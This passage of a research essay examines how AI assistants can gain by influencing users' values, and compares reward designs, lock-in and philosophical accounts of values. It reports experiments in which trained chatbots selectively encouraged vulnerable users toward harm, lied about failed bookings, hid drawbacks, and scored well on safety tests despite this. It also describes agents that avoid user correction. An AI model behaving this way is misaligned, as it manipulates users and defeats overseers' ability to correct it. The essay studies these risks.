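This constrained objective rules out influence by definition, but it also rules out most useful behaviour. In most of the examples that Carroll and colleagues examine, inaction is the only optimal policy under this objective. Since $\theta$ includes beliefs and emotions, the assistant could not cheer Alice up or tell her something true about nutrition that she wouldn't have learned anyway. Kanwal and Tran respond to this line of work by arguing that influence on preferences is neither bad in itself nor avoidable. If so, a designer cannot realistically ban influence and has to control what the AI gains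 from it instead.

### Path-specific objectives

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) try to build an AI that may affect people but gains nothing by doing so. They divide the state of the world into a robust part and a delicate part, $Z$. The delicate part consists of things, such as a person's political beliefs, that are easy to harm deliberately and for which designers cannot easily specify a good outcome.

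Farquhar and colleagues then draw a diagram with arrows from the AI's action to whatever it affects, and from there to the reward. If a path runs from the action through $Z$ to the reward, the AI can have an instrumental control incentive over $Z$, meaning that it can gain by using $Z$ as a means. A path-specific objective cuts that path out of the calculation. It scores an action $a$ as

$$U(a, \pi, Z_{\bar a}),$$

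where $\pi$ is the policy the AI expects to follow afterwards and $Z_{\bar a}$ is how the delicate state would have developed if the AI had taken a default action $\bar a$ instead. The action's effects on everything else still count. The designer can estimate $Z_{\bar a}$ by simulating a trusted policy, by assuming a rule for how $Z$ normally develops, or by holding $Z$ at its present value.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects the 10 points. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as though pushing would not move the person, so it has no incentive to push and takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent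 observes this and takes the short path.

An assistant built this way would score tonight's soothing as though Alice were going to stay worried, so it would expect a series of −5s from soothing her about fast food. If her doctor reassured her next month, the assistant would start its calculation from the relaxed Alice and could order the burger. Carroll and colleagues class this approach with natural shifts reward, but it is more responsive to changes the AI did not seek, because it restarts from the person's actual state at each decision. These include changes the AI causes by accident. If the ice-cream agent pushes the person in through a random slip, it takes the short path next.

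The designer pays for this in three ways:

- The AI passes up reward, such as the 9 extra points for the short path. Farquhar and colleagues intend this, because the reward function leaves out what matters about the person.
- For effects more than one step ahead, experiments generally cannot measure the quantity the AI needs. The designer would have to observe a world in which an action had its usual effect on Alice's kitchen but none on Alice, so the estimate relies on a simulation or on further assumptions.
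- Someone has to decide which parts of a person are delicate, and those parts have to be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at them are unlikely to damage them.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in a simulated recommender that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built in 2020, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who clicked became more loyal to the service, and all users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. Farquhar and colleagues treated preferences as delicate and loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. Across 100 runs, path-specific training reduced the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. A recommender that chose articles at random still caused some drift, because any exposure changes users' preferences in this simulation. Without stability, removing the incentive to change preferences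 reduces the drift but doesn't prevent it.

The 2020 study's own fix was to move recommenders between groups of users so that none could benefit from the users it had changed. In the rerun, this slowed drift at first because it slowed learning, but it eventually produced more drift.

### Training experiments

Studies of this kind established the incentive in simulated recommenders. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for it in chatbots. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety, and ran repeated rounds of training. In each round the model talked with simulated users, played by other language models, and training made highly rated replies more likely. Conversations lasted one or two turns, began from about 128,000 different openings, and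 covered four situations:

- In therapy conversations, users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave high ratings for encouragement. The model learned to encourage them.
- In booking conversations, the booking tool always failed and users disliked hearing about it. The model learned to claim success, or to talk users out of the trip.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience in the short term and rated later replies more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead.
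- In political conversations, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold, however extreme.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy conversations so that only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while advising everyone else properly. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, barely changed.

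The countermeasures worked poorly. Mixing in safety data, up to 75 per cent of the total, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped more. But in the booking conversations, the trained model stopped lying and instead steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

These results are good evidence that training for user approval can produce manipulation. They are weaker evidence for the influence incentive, because in the therapy and political conversations the model gained by giving users what they already wanted, not by changing them. In the booking conversations, the model changed users' beliefs. Only the advice conversations showed the full pattern, in which the model changed what users did and thereby how they later rated it, and Williams and colleagues call the feedback in that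 set-up unrealistic. They also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm over one or two steps, which they attribute to unstable training. The prediction that longer horizons make influence worse therefore remains largely untested in language models.

In the closest successor, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in adapted versions of the therapy, advice and political conversations. Half of the simulated users rewarded harmful replies. Eshuijs and colleagues measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the rest, and correlated this gap with model size. Larger models had a smaller gap in the therapy conversations (a rank correlation of −0.84) but a larger one in the advice and political conversations (0.81 and 0.72).

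To explain the reversal, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice conversations step by step. Presenting the chatbot as a therapist was enough to remove the positive correlation. The pattern came close to that of the therapy conversations only when the model was also told explicitly that a user was vulnerable and could no longer infer this from a validation-seeking writing style. Larger models seem better both at heeding explicit warnings and at exploiting subtle cues. Safety training also mattered, since two mid-sized models without it became about as exploitative in therapy conversations as the smallest chat models. Influence can thus be rewarded without a given model learning to exert it, though all the models tested were much smaller than today's leading systems.

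Approval from an audience can have similar effects. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two models of about 8 billion parameters to win over simulated customers, voters and social media readers. The table gives the percentage of messages that another model flagged before and after training. It covers the version of training in which the models also learned to predict the audience's reasoning.

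| Behaviour | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91 → 1.27 | 2.28 → 2.60 |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70 → 7.23 | 5.08 → 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69 → 29.87 | 23.02 → 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 → 4.79 | 7.78 → 5.53 |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 → 1.86 | 0.98 → 1.37 |

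Nine of the ten rates rose, most by a small absolute amount, and one fell. The simulated audience had fixed personalities and chose between messages once, so this experiment also measures what wins approval from people who stay the same.

Simulated users may be a poor guide to real ones, so evidence from live products is valuable. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that models are more sycophantic than their users in real conversations, but less sycophantic than simulated users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot partly on the heart reactions that users leave on about one message in a thousand. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the most strongly trained version received 28 per cent more hearts, but its helpfulness score fell by 16 per cent. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72 to 2.8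 per cent, because people tend to leave hearts when a conversation ends. Han and colleagues did not test whether the users' values changed.

*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) describes a direct attempt to train for long-term behaviour. The researchers work mainly at Slingshot AI, which makes the mental-health chatbot they tested. In simulated conversations, choosing replies by whether users would return days later raised predicted retention less than half as much as choosing by a mixture of 26 signals, because a return visit days later gives little information about which reply was better. Choosing replies by user agreement alone achieved 95 per cent of the mixture's gain. Training for agreement and similar signals also led users to write less, which made them seem less distressed when they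 were probably just disclosing less. These results suggest that present methods struggle to optimise long-term behaviour directly, but that short-term approval can serve as a shortcut.

Pandering is common in current models too. *FIGS* (2026), a test of sycophancy over several turns, reports failure rates of about 40 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and about 70 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, though these rates do not show whether training for approval caused the behaviour. Pandering may change people even if the model gains nothing from the change. *CoMPASS* (2026) cites a mathematical model by Chandra and colleagues in which sustained sycophancy leads even an ideally rational user into delusion. An AI rewarded for engagement, however, could gain from the change. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued more than twice as long after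 messages expressing romantic interest as after other messages. This is only a correlation, but a system trained on conversation length would learn from it.

### Following a person without steering them

There is still a case for letting a person's current values count. An assistant that follows Alice's current judgement respects her right to change her mind, and it can also correct its mistakes. If developers misread Alice's values at the start, they can discover the error from her later reactions, whereas a target measured once preserves it. In the clickbait example, an AI maximising initial reward would show clickbait for ever, because every step would still score 3 by the standards the user had when trusting. Only the disillusioned user's lower scores reveal the damage. But this advantage weakens as the AI gains influence over the reactions it learns from.

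Under real-time reward, the AI's target updates as the person changes, and the AI plans over those updates. It adds up the scores that the person's future selves would give, so it gains by turning the person into someone who gives higher scores. The path-specific agent also updates its target, but it doesn't plan over the updates and has no incentive to change the person. This is good reason to think that the incentive comes mainly from optimising over a person's future states, and that following the person's changing values does not create it.

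Even a system trained on single replies can gain by influencing users, because they rate a reply after it has affected them. To follow Alice's changing values without rewarding influence, a designer would have to score each reply by the values she held just before it, which are harder to collect than a thumbs-up. Even then, the assistant could change her by accident, as the random recommender changed its users. For example, its friendly manner might soothe her, and the scoring would neither reward nor penalize that effect.

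## Testing the fixed snapshot: value lock-in and neglect of the later person

A simpler way to stop an assistant from gaining from changes in Alice is to use initial reward, which gives every dinner the score she gave it at the reference time. Her later ratings never enter the total, so the assistant gains no reward directly from soothing her, flattering her or hiding bad news.

A snapshot has practical advantages too. An assistant that tracks Alice's values as they change has to keep inferring them from her messages, purchases or movements, which also reveal a lot else about her. A snapshot needs only one measurement. It is also harder to hijack, since someone who breaks into Alice's account can't change the values the assistant serves by pretending to be Alice and saying she has changed her mind.

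Carroll and colleagues agree that initial reward removes what they call direct incentives to influence a person. Indirect incentives remain, because Alice's later values still affect events that count toward the score. For example, they affect what she buys and cooks, so an assistant scored on her meals can raise its score by influencing her values.

### Mistakes kept from the reference time

Carroll and colleagues give the example of a therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial preferences. If the client approves of unhealthy patterns of thought when the developers measure those preferences, the chatbot will probably encourage the patterns, even if the client was bound to question them later.

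Bob's case shows how a snapshot can lock in such a mistake. When he started in his natural state, the highest-scoring policy under initial reward was to leave him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers measure his values, showing him the theories scores +100 at every step and stopping scores −100. Over five steps, the system scores +500 by continuing and −500 by stopping. Even if Bob returns to his natural state halfway through and no longer wants the content, the highest-scoring policy is still to show it to him, which makes him a conspiracy theorist again.

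Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. The AI keeps pursuing whatever the person favoured when the developers learned the reward, even if the person later changes their mind for good reasons. Value lock-in means that a person's own values can no longer be revised, or only with great difficulty. Reward lock-in does not always cause value lock-in. An assistant might keep ordering salads for Alice after she has stopped wanting them, without affecting what she thinks of salads. In Bob's case, reward lock-in does cause value lock-in, because the system has to keep him converted in order to do what the snapshot rewards.

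Developers could take a new snapshot every few months, but Carroll and colleagues doubt that this would always be enough. By the next snapshot, the system will have kept Bob a conspiracy theorist, and he will tell the developers that he wants more of the same.

### Objections that carry no weight

Suppose that two years after her first request, Alice's values have changed and she asks the assistant to stop policing her meals. Under initial reward, her request does not change any score, so the assistant treats her objection as an obstacle to plan around, like a closed shop. It may give way one evening if that leads to healthier dinners later, but her objection itself gives it no reason to stop.

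A designer might try to fix this by recording that the early Alice also wanted her later self to be content, as some people surely do. But part of the score would then depend on the later Alice's contentment, so the assistant would again gain by making her easier to satisfy.

### The reluctant poet

The most surprising failure is that a snapshot can reward an AI for moving someone away from the values it recorded. Carroll and colleagues again use Derek, the would-be poet, as their example. He wants a poet's life even if it wouldn't make him happy, and once he has it, he will score every further step at −10.

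Carroll and colleagues have the later Derek give −10 points to each step in which the assistant urges him into poetry or keeps him at it. Suppose that the early Derek gives each of these steps 10 points, and that both give 0 to each step in which the assistant leaves him alone. Over ten steps, urging him throughout scores 100 under initial reward. If each step is instead scored by the Derek who lives through it, the first gets 10 and the other nine get −90 between them, for a total of −80. Leaving him alone scores 0 either way. Initial reward therefore favours a life that Derek hates after the first step, and the longer he lives it, the lower the total by his own later scores.

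The assistant gains nothing from Derek's dislike of poetry, but the dislike comes with the life that the snapshot rewards, and the score doesn't penalize it. This outcome can fairly be defended if the early Derek knew the life might not make him happy and wanted it anyway, because the assistant then did as he wished. But an early Derek who wrongly expected to love being a poet could have given the same scores, and initial reward would treat him the same way.

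With Alice, the indirect incentive works in the opposite direction. The snapshot removed the assistant's reward for soothing her, but it created a reward for frightening her. Suppose she orders some of her own meals and would have fast food twice a week if she were relaxed. By the original scores, seven healthy dinners earn 35 points, while five healthy dinners and two burgers earn 15. The assistant would gain 20 points a week by keeping her worried. It could do this without lying, by passing on every alarming article about heart disease.

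### A snapshot renewed at every step

These failures all involve a snapshot that the designer takes once. A designer could instead take a new one at every step. At step $k$ the AI would maximise

$$\sum_{t=k}^{H-1} R_{\theta_k}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

and at the next step it would replace $\theta_k$ with $\theta_{k+1}$ and plan again. The later Alice would then have her say when her time came. Yet, as with the path-specific agent, the AI would gain nothing directly by turning her into someone more easily pleased.

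Whether this works depends on whether the AI foresees the renewal. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the equivalent problem for an AI's own reward function, meaning the program that computes its score and that its user can update. In their example, an agent moves objects around a grid. Its user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the program mistakenly rewards rocks, and it gets corrected if the agent passes the user. Everitt and colleagues work out the best behaviour for three kinds of agent:

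- An ordinary agent maximises whatever score the program gives at each step. It alters the program to reward both objects, then collects both.
- An agent that plans by its current program, and foresees that a correction would redirect its later actions, avoids the user and gathers rocks. By its current program, a future spent on diamonds would be a failure.
- An agent that plans by its current program as though that program would guide all its later actions sees no advantage in avoiding the user. It gets corrected and gathers diamonds.

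Suppose Alice scores fast food at −5 and a healthy dinner at 5, but she is about to spend a week away with friends that will change those scores to 8 and 2. Her assistant is planning the ten dinners after her return and could talk her out of going. If the assistant uses a renewed snapshot and foresees the change, it expects to order ten burgers after the trip, which total −50 by her current scores. If she stays home, it expects to order ten healthy dinners, which total 50. It therefore gains 100 points by stopping the trip.

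| Type of snapshot | Dinners if Alice goes away | Gain from stopping the trip, if the assistant orders all dinners | Gain if Alice orders for herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken once | Healthy | 0 | 100 |
| Renewed, and the AI foresees it | Burgers | 100 | 100 |
| Renewed, and the AI ignores it | Burgers | 0 | 100 |

The last column of the table shows where the analogy fails. Everitt and colleagues' proof about the agent that ignores renewal assumes that its reward function is private, meaning that the function has no direct effect on the outside world. A program on a computer might meet this assumption, but Alice's values don't, because she acts on them. If she orders her own dinners, every version of the assistant expects ten burgers after the trip and gains by stopping the trip.

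The proof also assumes that the reward function scores only the state of the world, not what the function itself will later become. But people have wishes about their own later values, and Alice's first request expressed one. So the result for software gives some reason to build assistants that don't take future updates to their targets into account when planning, but it doesn't guarantee that they would leave Alice free to change.

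Ignoring future changes to the reward function causes problems even for software. The agent may waste effort moving rocks into the goal area, only to move them out again after the user corrects the function. It also won't protect the function from accidental changes, which an agent that foresees them would try to prevent. Everitt and colleagues think the better choice depends on whether it matters more to guard the reward function or to let the user change it. A designer might make this choice by accident when choosing a standard learning algorithm. According to analyses the paper cites, some variants of SARSA may naturally take such changes into account, whereas Q-learning may naturally ignore them.

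Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans for corrections without resisting them. It tries to satisfy the reward function the user intends, which it can't observe, so it treats whatever the user says as evidence about that function. This gives it a reason to listen to the user, and possibly to interrogate them. This approach suits the grid, where the user wanted diamonds all along. But if Alice's values have really changed, her two requests reflect different values, and an agent that assumes they reflect the same ones may dismiss the later request as a mistake.

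### How far a stored model could hold someone back

So far the argument has concerned what the best policy would be. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, models how far an assistant with an out-of-date picture of its user might slow that user down. It represents values as positions in a space. $V$ is the user's position, $M$ is the assistant's stored model of it, and $E$ is the position that best suits the user's social environment. For one user and one assistant,

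$$\dot V = \alpha (M - V) + w(E - V), \qquad \dot M = \lambda (V - M).$$

The dots mean rates of change. As the user learns from experience, they move towards the environment at a rate set by $w$. They also move towards the assistant's stored model at a rate set by $\alpha$. The assistant updates its model at a rate set by $\lambda$, so if $\lambda$ is small, its snapshot becomes outdated.

Now let the environment drift at a steady speed $v$. In the long run the user and the stored model both move at that speed too. The second equation then gives $V - M = v/\lambda$, which is how far the model trails the user. Putting this into the first equation gives the user's lag behind the environment:

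$$E - V = \frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}\, v.$$

The paper's default settings are $\alpha = 0.1$, $w = 0.05$, $\lambda = 0.1$ and a drift of 0.002 per step. With these settings the lag is 0.08, compared with 0.04 if there were no pull from an assistant. Reducing $\lambda$ to 0.01 increases the lag to 0.44, eleven times the lag without the pull.

A snapshot that nobody ever renews corresponds to $\lambda = 0$, where the formula breaks down because it divides by zero. The paper's proof that the system settles down covers only positive values of $\lambda$. But the first equation is easy to solve when $M$ stays fixed. If everything starts at zero, the user eventually moves at the speed

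$$\frac{w}{\alpha + w}\, v,$$

which is a third of the environment's speed at these settings. The gap therefore never settles. It grows by about 0.0013 per step and reaches about 1.34 after 1,000 steps.

The same difference appears in the model after a sudden change. Suppose the environment jumps by 0.8, as in some of the paper's simulations, and then stays put. If the snapshot is renewed at any rate ($\lambda > 0$), the user eventually catches up, though perhaps very slowly. If the snapshot is permanent ($\lambda = 0$), the user stops a third of the way there and remains 0.53 short for good.

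All these results depend on the term $\alpha(M - V)$, which represents the assistant pulling its user towards its stored picture of them. The paper assumes this pull and does not measure it. It argues that people trust an assistant that behaves consistently with their values, and that trusted assistants are influential. That is plausible, but an assistant could also act on stale values without changing its user's mind. With $\alpha = 0$, the user's lag would stay at 0.04 however stale the assistant's model became. The harm would then be meals that Alice no longer wants, which she could notice and complain about.

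The model also keeps the pull constant even when it predicts that people will stop using the assistant. The chance that someone uses it falls as the gap between the user and the stored model widens. At $\lambda = 0.01$ this chance is still about 82 per cent, even though the user lags far behind the environment. The paper calls this a trust trap, because the user judges the assistant by how well it matches them, and the two have fallen behind together. For a permanent snapshot, the chance is only about 11 per cent after 1,000 steps, but the model still applies the full pull. The steadily growing gap at $\lambda = 0$ is therefore probably an overestimate for anyone who is free to switch to something else.

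The paper also assumes that moving with the environment is good for people. It acknowledges that a society can drift towards something harmful, such as weaker protection of human rights, and that an anchor to older values might then protect people. This complicates its proposed remedy of weakening the pull whenever the user is far from where the environment would lead them, because the assistant would need to know which values are the right ones to move towards. The paper calls the mechanism an abstraction that would need substitute signals in practice.

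### Lock-in among many users

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study lock-in among many people who use the same language model. Developers train the model on what people believe, the model repeats those beliefs to its users, and developers then train the next version on what the users now say. Users may take the model's agreement as independent support for their views, when it partly comes from those same views. Qiu and colleagues suspect this loop leads a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly change.

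In their mathematical version, $N - 1$ people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. The people keep receiving fresh evidence, and they also learn from the AI, which learns only from them. Let $a$ be the weight the AI gives to each person's reported belief and $b$ the weight each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means taking a report at face value. If

$$(N-1)\,ab > 1,$$

the group is certain to become confident in a wrong answer. Otherwise everyone converges on the truth. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. Qiu and colleagues add that large groups will not automatically cross it, since people tend to give less weight to an opinion drawn from a larger crowd. For Alice alone with a personal assistant, the product of the two weights would have to exceed 1, so at least one of them would have to trust the other's reports beyond face value.

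In the DeepMind model, an assistant that learns faster from its user does less harm, but in the model of Qiu and colleagues, an AI that learns more strongly from its users is more likely to lock them in. The results differ because users in the second model count their own opinions, repeated by the AI, as new evidence, so every round of learning makes them more confident. Whether frequent renewal protects Alice therefore depends partly on whether she realises that the assistant got its opinions from her.

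Qiu and colleagues also ran simulations with 100 agents, all played by a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum and repeatedly consulted an authority that had formed its own view by reading theirs. On all four topics, the group converged near one extreme. This shows that the loop can make opinions more alike among copies of one language model that are told how far to trust the authority, but it falls far short of showing the same effect in people.

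For evidence from people, they turned to WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They measured the diversity of the concepts in users' messages, concentrating on those related to morality, politics or religion. The results were mixed:

- Over the year, the diversity of these concepts fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5.
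- At each of the three model updates they could examine, the trend in diversity turned downwards on their main measure. Some of their other measures gave weaker or conflicting results for one of the GPT-3.5 updates.
- Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures suggested that updates reduced each person's diversity, but only two of these effects were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped. A drop in diversity is also a much weaker effect than lock-in. Someone may mention fewer moral topics because they now use the chatbot for fewer things, while their values are unchanged and still open to revision.

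The developers of these models also kept updating them, so the WildChat data provide little evidence about permanent snapshots. If the hypothesis is right, it mainly points to a risk in renewing snapshots, and it supports Carroll and colleagues' doubt that periodic retraining would free someone who is already locked in.

### Whether blocking a change is a harm

All these arguments depend on the premise that it is bad to keep someone from changing. A sceptic could ask why. If Alice's present values are decent and the assistant serves them well, it is hard to say what she loses by never acquiring others.

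Nora Ammann answers with the example of a society that systematically or arbitrarily stops people from taking up pursuits that might change them. Most people would call it authoritarian, even if everyone in it got what they currently wanted. Its members would lack both protection from arbitrary power and the freedom, described by the philosopher Charles Taylor, to determine the shape of their own lives. Ammann adds that people who want this freedom for themselves have reason to want it for everyone, and that someone designing a society without knowing their own place in it would protect this freedom. She also extends John Stuart Mill's argument for liberty, reasoning that because people have often been wrong about what is valuable, they should act on their best current view but keep the ability to revise it.

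The argument from error is probably the strongest, because it requires only that a snapshot of someone's values might contain mistakes and that the person might later find them. It doesn't require values to improve over time.

This ability can weaken even if nobody forbids anything. Ammann draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of value collapse, in which people write down a simplified version of what they care about, such as a grade average or a step count, and gradually stop noticing what it leaves out, so they can't correct the omission. A human recruiter who reads job applications may discover partway through that the firm needs a different kind of person, but an AI that filters applications by the original criteria will remove the candidates who would have prompted that discovery. Similarly, an assistant that suggests hobbies to fit a fixed record of someone's values will rarely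 suggest a hobby that would have changed those values. This process is milder than reconverting Bob, and more likely, because it doesn't require a plan to influence anybody.

One reply is that people want to keep some of their values. Most parents would refuse a painless treatment that made them indifferent to their children, however satisfied they would be afterwards. Supporters of this view say that people's ideas about how to achieve their ultimate values should be free to change, but the ultimate values should be preserved. Those values may include standards for how the rest should change. If the supporters are right, a snapshot of a person's ultimate values would block only changes that nobody should want.

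It is hard to tell which commitments to keep. People confuse their ultimate values with their means of achieving them, and a developer taking a snapshot will record some of each. Alice's rule against fast food might express a lasting concern for her health or a passing fear. The reply therefore supports keeping some commitments, but gives little support for keeping everything a reward function contains at the reference time.

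Some writers describe this as a choice between static and dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system pursues what people wanted when developers trained it, while a dynamically aligned system pursues whatever people want when it acts. The case for dynamic alignment is strongest for systems that will outlast the people who set their targets. If today's moral views are mistaken about whose suffering counts, a long-lived static system would keep acting on that mistake after people had corrected their views.

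Later generations might need to change even a system that warns people away from buried nuclear waste, either to update the language of the warning or to let engineers in. Such a system seems like a good candidate for static alignment because almost anyone who wanted to change its purpose would have bad intentions. Defenders of dynamic alignment conclude that it needs protection against malicious changes, but that people should remain able to make legitimate ones.

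Their claim that dynamic systems would also restrict people less is less convincing. They argue that a static system can gain by keeping people exactly as they were, while a dynamic one can gain by steering them towards whatever is easiest to satisfy, which at least allows some development. But Bob's conversion under real-time reward was also a kind of development, and the system that produced it would have kept him from changing again. Both kinds of system can gain by preventing changes that a person might have had good reason to make.

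Alice's first request is a hard case for either side. An assistant that gave in to her first craving would fail to respect a choice she was entitled to make. But she made that choice for reasons, and she may not have meant it to hold once they no longer applied. If the snapshot records only her refusal of fast food, an assistant following it will enforce that refusal just as strictly after the reasons are gone.

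## Choosing what to freeze: verdicts or dispositions

A snapshot can freeze Alice's verdicts, which are her judgements about particular things, such as what she refuses to eat. It can also freeze her dispositions, which are her ways of forming and revising those judgements.

Let $d_0(a, I)$ be the score Alice would give to action $a$ if she had information $I$ and judged as she does at the reference time. Let $I_0$ be what she knew then and $I_t$ what she has been able to learn by a later time $t$. An AI that freezes her verdicts scores a later dinner at $d_0(a, I_0)$, and one that freezes her dispositions scores it at $d_0(a, I_t)$.

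Suppose Alice's first request also ruled out eggs, which she scored at −5 because she had read in an article that they were bad for her heart. Her doctor then tests her and says that eggs are fine. Alice has always trusted her doctor over articles, and with this news she would score eggs at 6. An assistant that follows her frozen verdict still refuses to cook an omelette, while one that follows her frozen dispositions cooks it, as the early Alice would have told it to do given the doctor's news.

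But the snapshot keeps all of Alice's dispositions, including the ones she isn't proud of. Suppose she also yields to flattery. If someone praises her discipline and says she has earned a treat, she scores a burger at 8 and a healthy dinner at 5. The compliment counts as part of the information $I_t$, so an assistant that maximises $d_0(a, I_t)$ and supplies some of that information gains 3 points an evening by flattering her and ordering burgers. It can do this without changing her dispositions, by exploiting one she had at the start.

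A designer could respond by controlling which inputs count, for example by including the doctor's reports and ignoring compliments. The result then depends on who chooses the inputs. A burger chain would choose different ones, and could do so using only true statements. Alice could choose them herself, since she probably wishes she were less easily flattered. But then one of her dispositions overrules another, and the designer still has to decide which takes priority.

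### Lewis and the meaning of "we"

The problem of choosing the inputs also arises in philosophy. In *Dispositional theories of value*, David Lewis (1999) proposes that values are exactly those things that we would tend to value if conditions were ideal. He adds that this definition leaves several questions open, including which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. Excluding flattery is part of an answer to the first question, and the second matters when people's dispositions change.

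If someone asks where the mayor should live in 2040, "the mayor" could mean today's mayor or whoever holds the office then. "We" is ambiguous in the same way. On a rigidified reading, it means us with our current dispositions, even when we talk about other times, while on an unrigidified reading it means us with whatever dispositions we have at the time in question.

Suppose two years of warm conversation with her assistant change Alice, so that she would now value comfort over health even after calm reflection with all the facts. On the rigidified reading, health still matters more for her, and she has become worse at recognising it. On the unrigidified reading, comfort now matters more, and the assistant made it so. The assistant gets no credit for changing her on the rigidified reading, but a good change would also count as a loss of judgement on that reading, even if Alice had learned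 from her friends that she used to be too cautious.

Rigidifying doesn't determine whether the earlier or the later Alice's dispositions count as the present ones. The later Alice can use the same definition to refer to her own present dispositions and conclude that the earlier Alice was the one who judged badly. Lewis says his theory doesn't quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but that it "comes too close for comfort".

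Yudkowsky's *Morality as Fixed Computation* applies a rigidified view to AI. It describes an AI built to do what its programmer wants. Like the assistant that soothes Alice, this AI has an incentive to make those wants easier to satisfy. Yudkowsky compares it to a calculator that, when someone enters 2 + 3, works out what it will itself display instead of the sum. Any answer it displays is therefore correct, whereas an ordinary calculator can get the sum wrong.

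Yudkowsky thinks that people who ask what is right resemble an ordinary calculator, in that they are asking a fixed question, though they couldn't write it down in full. New arguments may change their ultimate values, and even what they accept as an argument, but these changes all come from one starting point. This amounts to freezing dispositions and letting verdicts change. Freezing dispositions is harder for people than for calculators, because nobody has a copy of the question outside the person's head.

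Michael Smith (1989), at the same symposium as Lewis, defended a view that would make the starting point matter much less. He held that an act is right if a person would want to do it after deliberating by valid principles of reason, and that every rational creature who deliberated this way would share the desire. One candidate principle is that relieving someone's pain is desirable, other things being equal. If such principles exist, the earlier and later Alice would agree about cruelty once both had reasoned well. Smith accepted that they might not exist, and Lewis rejected the idea that rationality alone could determine what we value. Even if Smith was right about morality, his principles would do little to settle how much Alice should care about a long life compared with a pleasant one.

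It is also hard to find out what someone's dispositions were at a given time. The obvious method is to work out how the person would have responded to a test. Lewis's *Finkish Dispositions* reports that the philosopher C. B. Martin refuted this simple account of dispositions, because dispositions come and go, and the test itself can remove the one it is meant to reveal. Suppose Alice trusts her doctor at the reference time, but a month spent thinking about whom to trust would make her suspicious of everybody. A simulation of that month would show the suspicion that the reflection produced, when the designer wanted the disposition she started with.

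### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not his volition, which is what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. To find his volition, we freeze his disposition and add one new fact, as with Alice's eggs.

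The full proposal covers all of humankind and adds much more than facts. The AI would act on what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had matured together, to the extent that their wishes agreed. The clause about the people we wished we were deals with flattery. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred wants to kill Steve and claims that he is protecting others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that nobody should kill out of hatred, and with less of it he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. By the same reasoning, Alice's wish to be less easily flattered would count against the burger.

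Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far to trust an extrapolation:

- Spread is how unpredictable the result is.
- Muddle is how far the person's wishes contradict one another.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.

When these are high, the AI should be slow to act on a positive wish but still take warnings seriously. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecake we have. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

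Yudkowsky sets a much tighter limit for people helping one another. A friend shouldn't extrapolate another person's wishes past the point where that person would readily agree, because people predict each other badly and are too fond of interfering for someone's own good. A personal assistant held to this limit could cook Alice's eggs, but it couldn't overhaul her diet just because a far wiser Alice would approve.

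The proposal fixes a starting procedure, which the programmers choose before launch and which begins with the people alive at the time. Neither the procedure nor this initial group has to be permanent. The procedure may rewrite or replace itself if people's extrapolated wishes favour that, and the result may change as humanity makes decisions that nobody could have predicted. The choice of starting procedure could still have permanent effects. Yudkowsky says that different satisfactory starting points might converge, or might lead to different final procedures, each consistent by its own standards.

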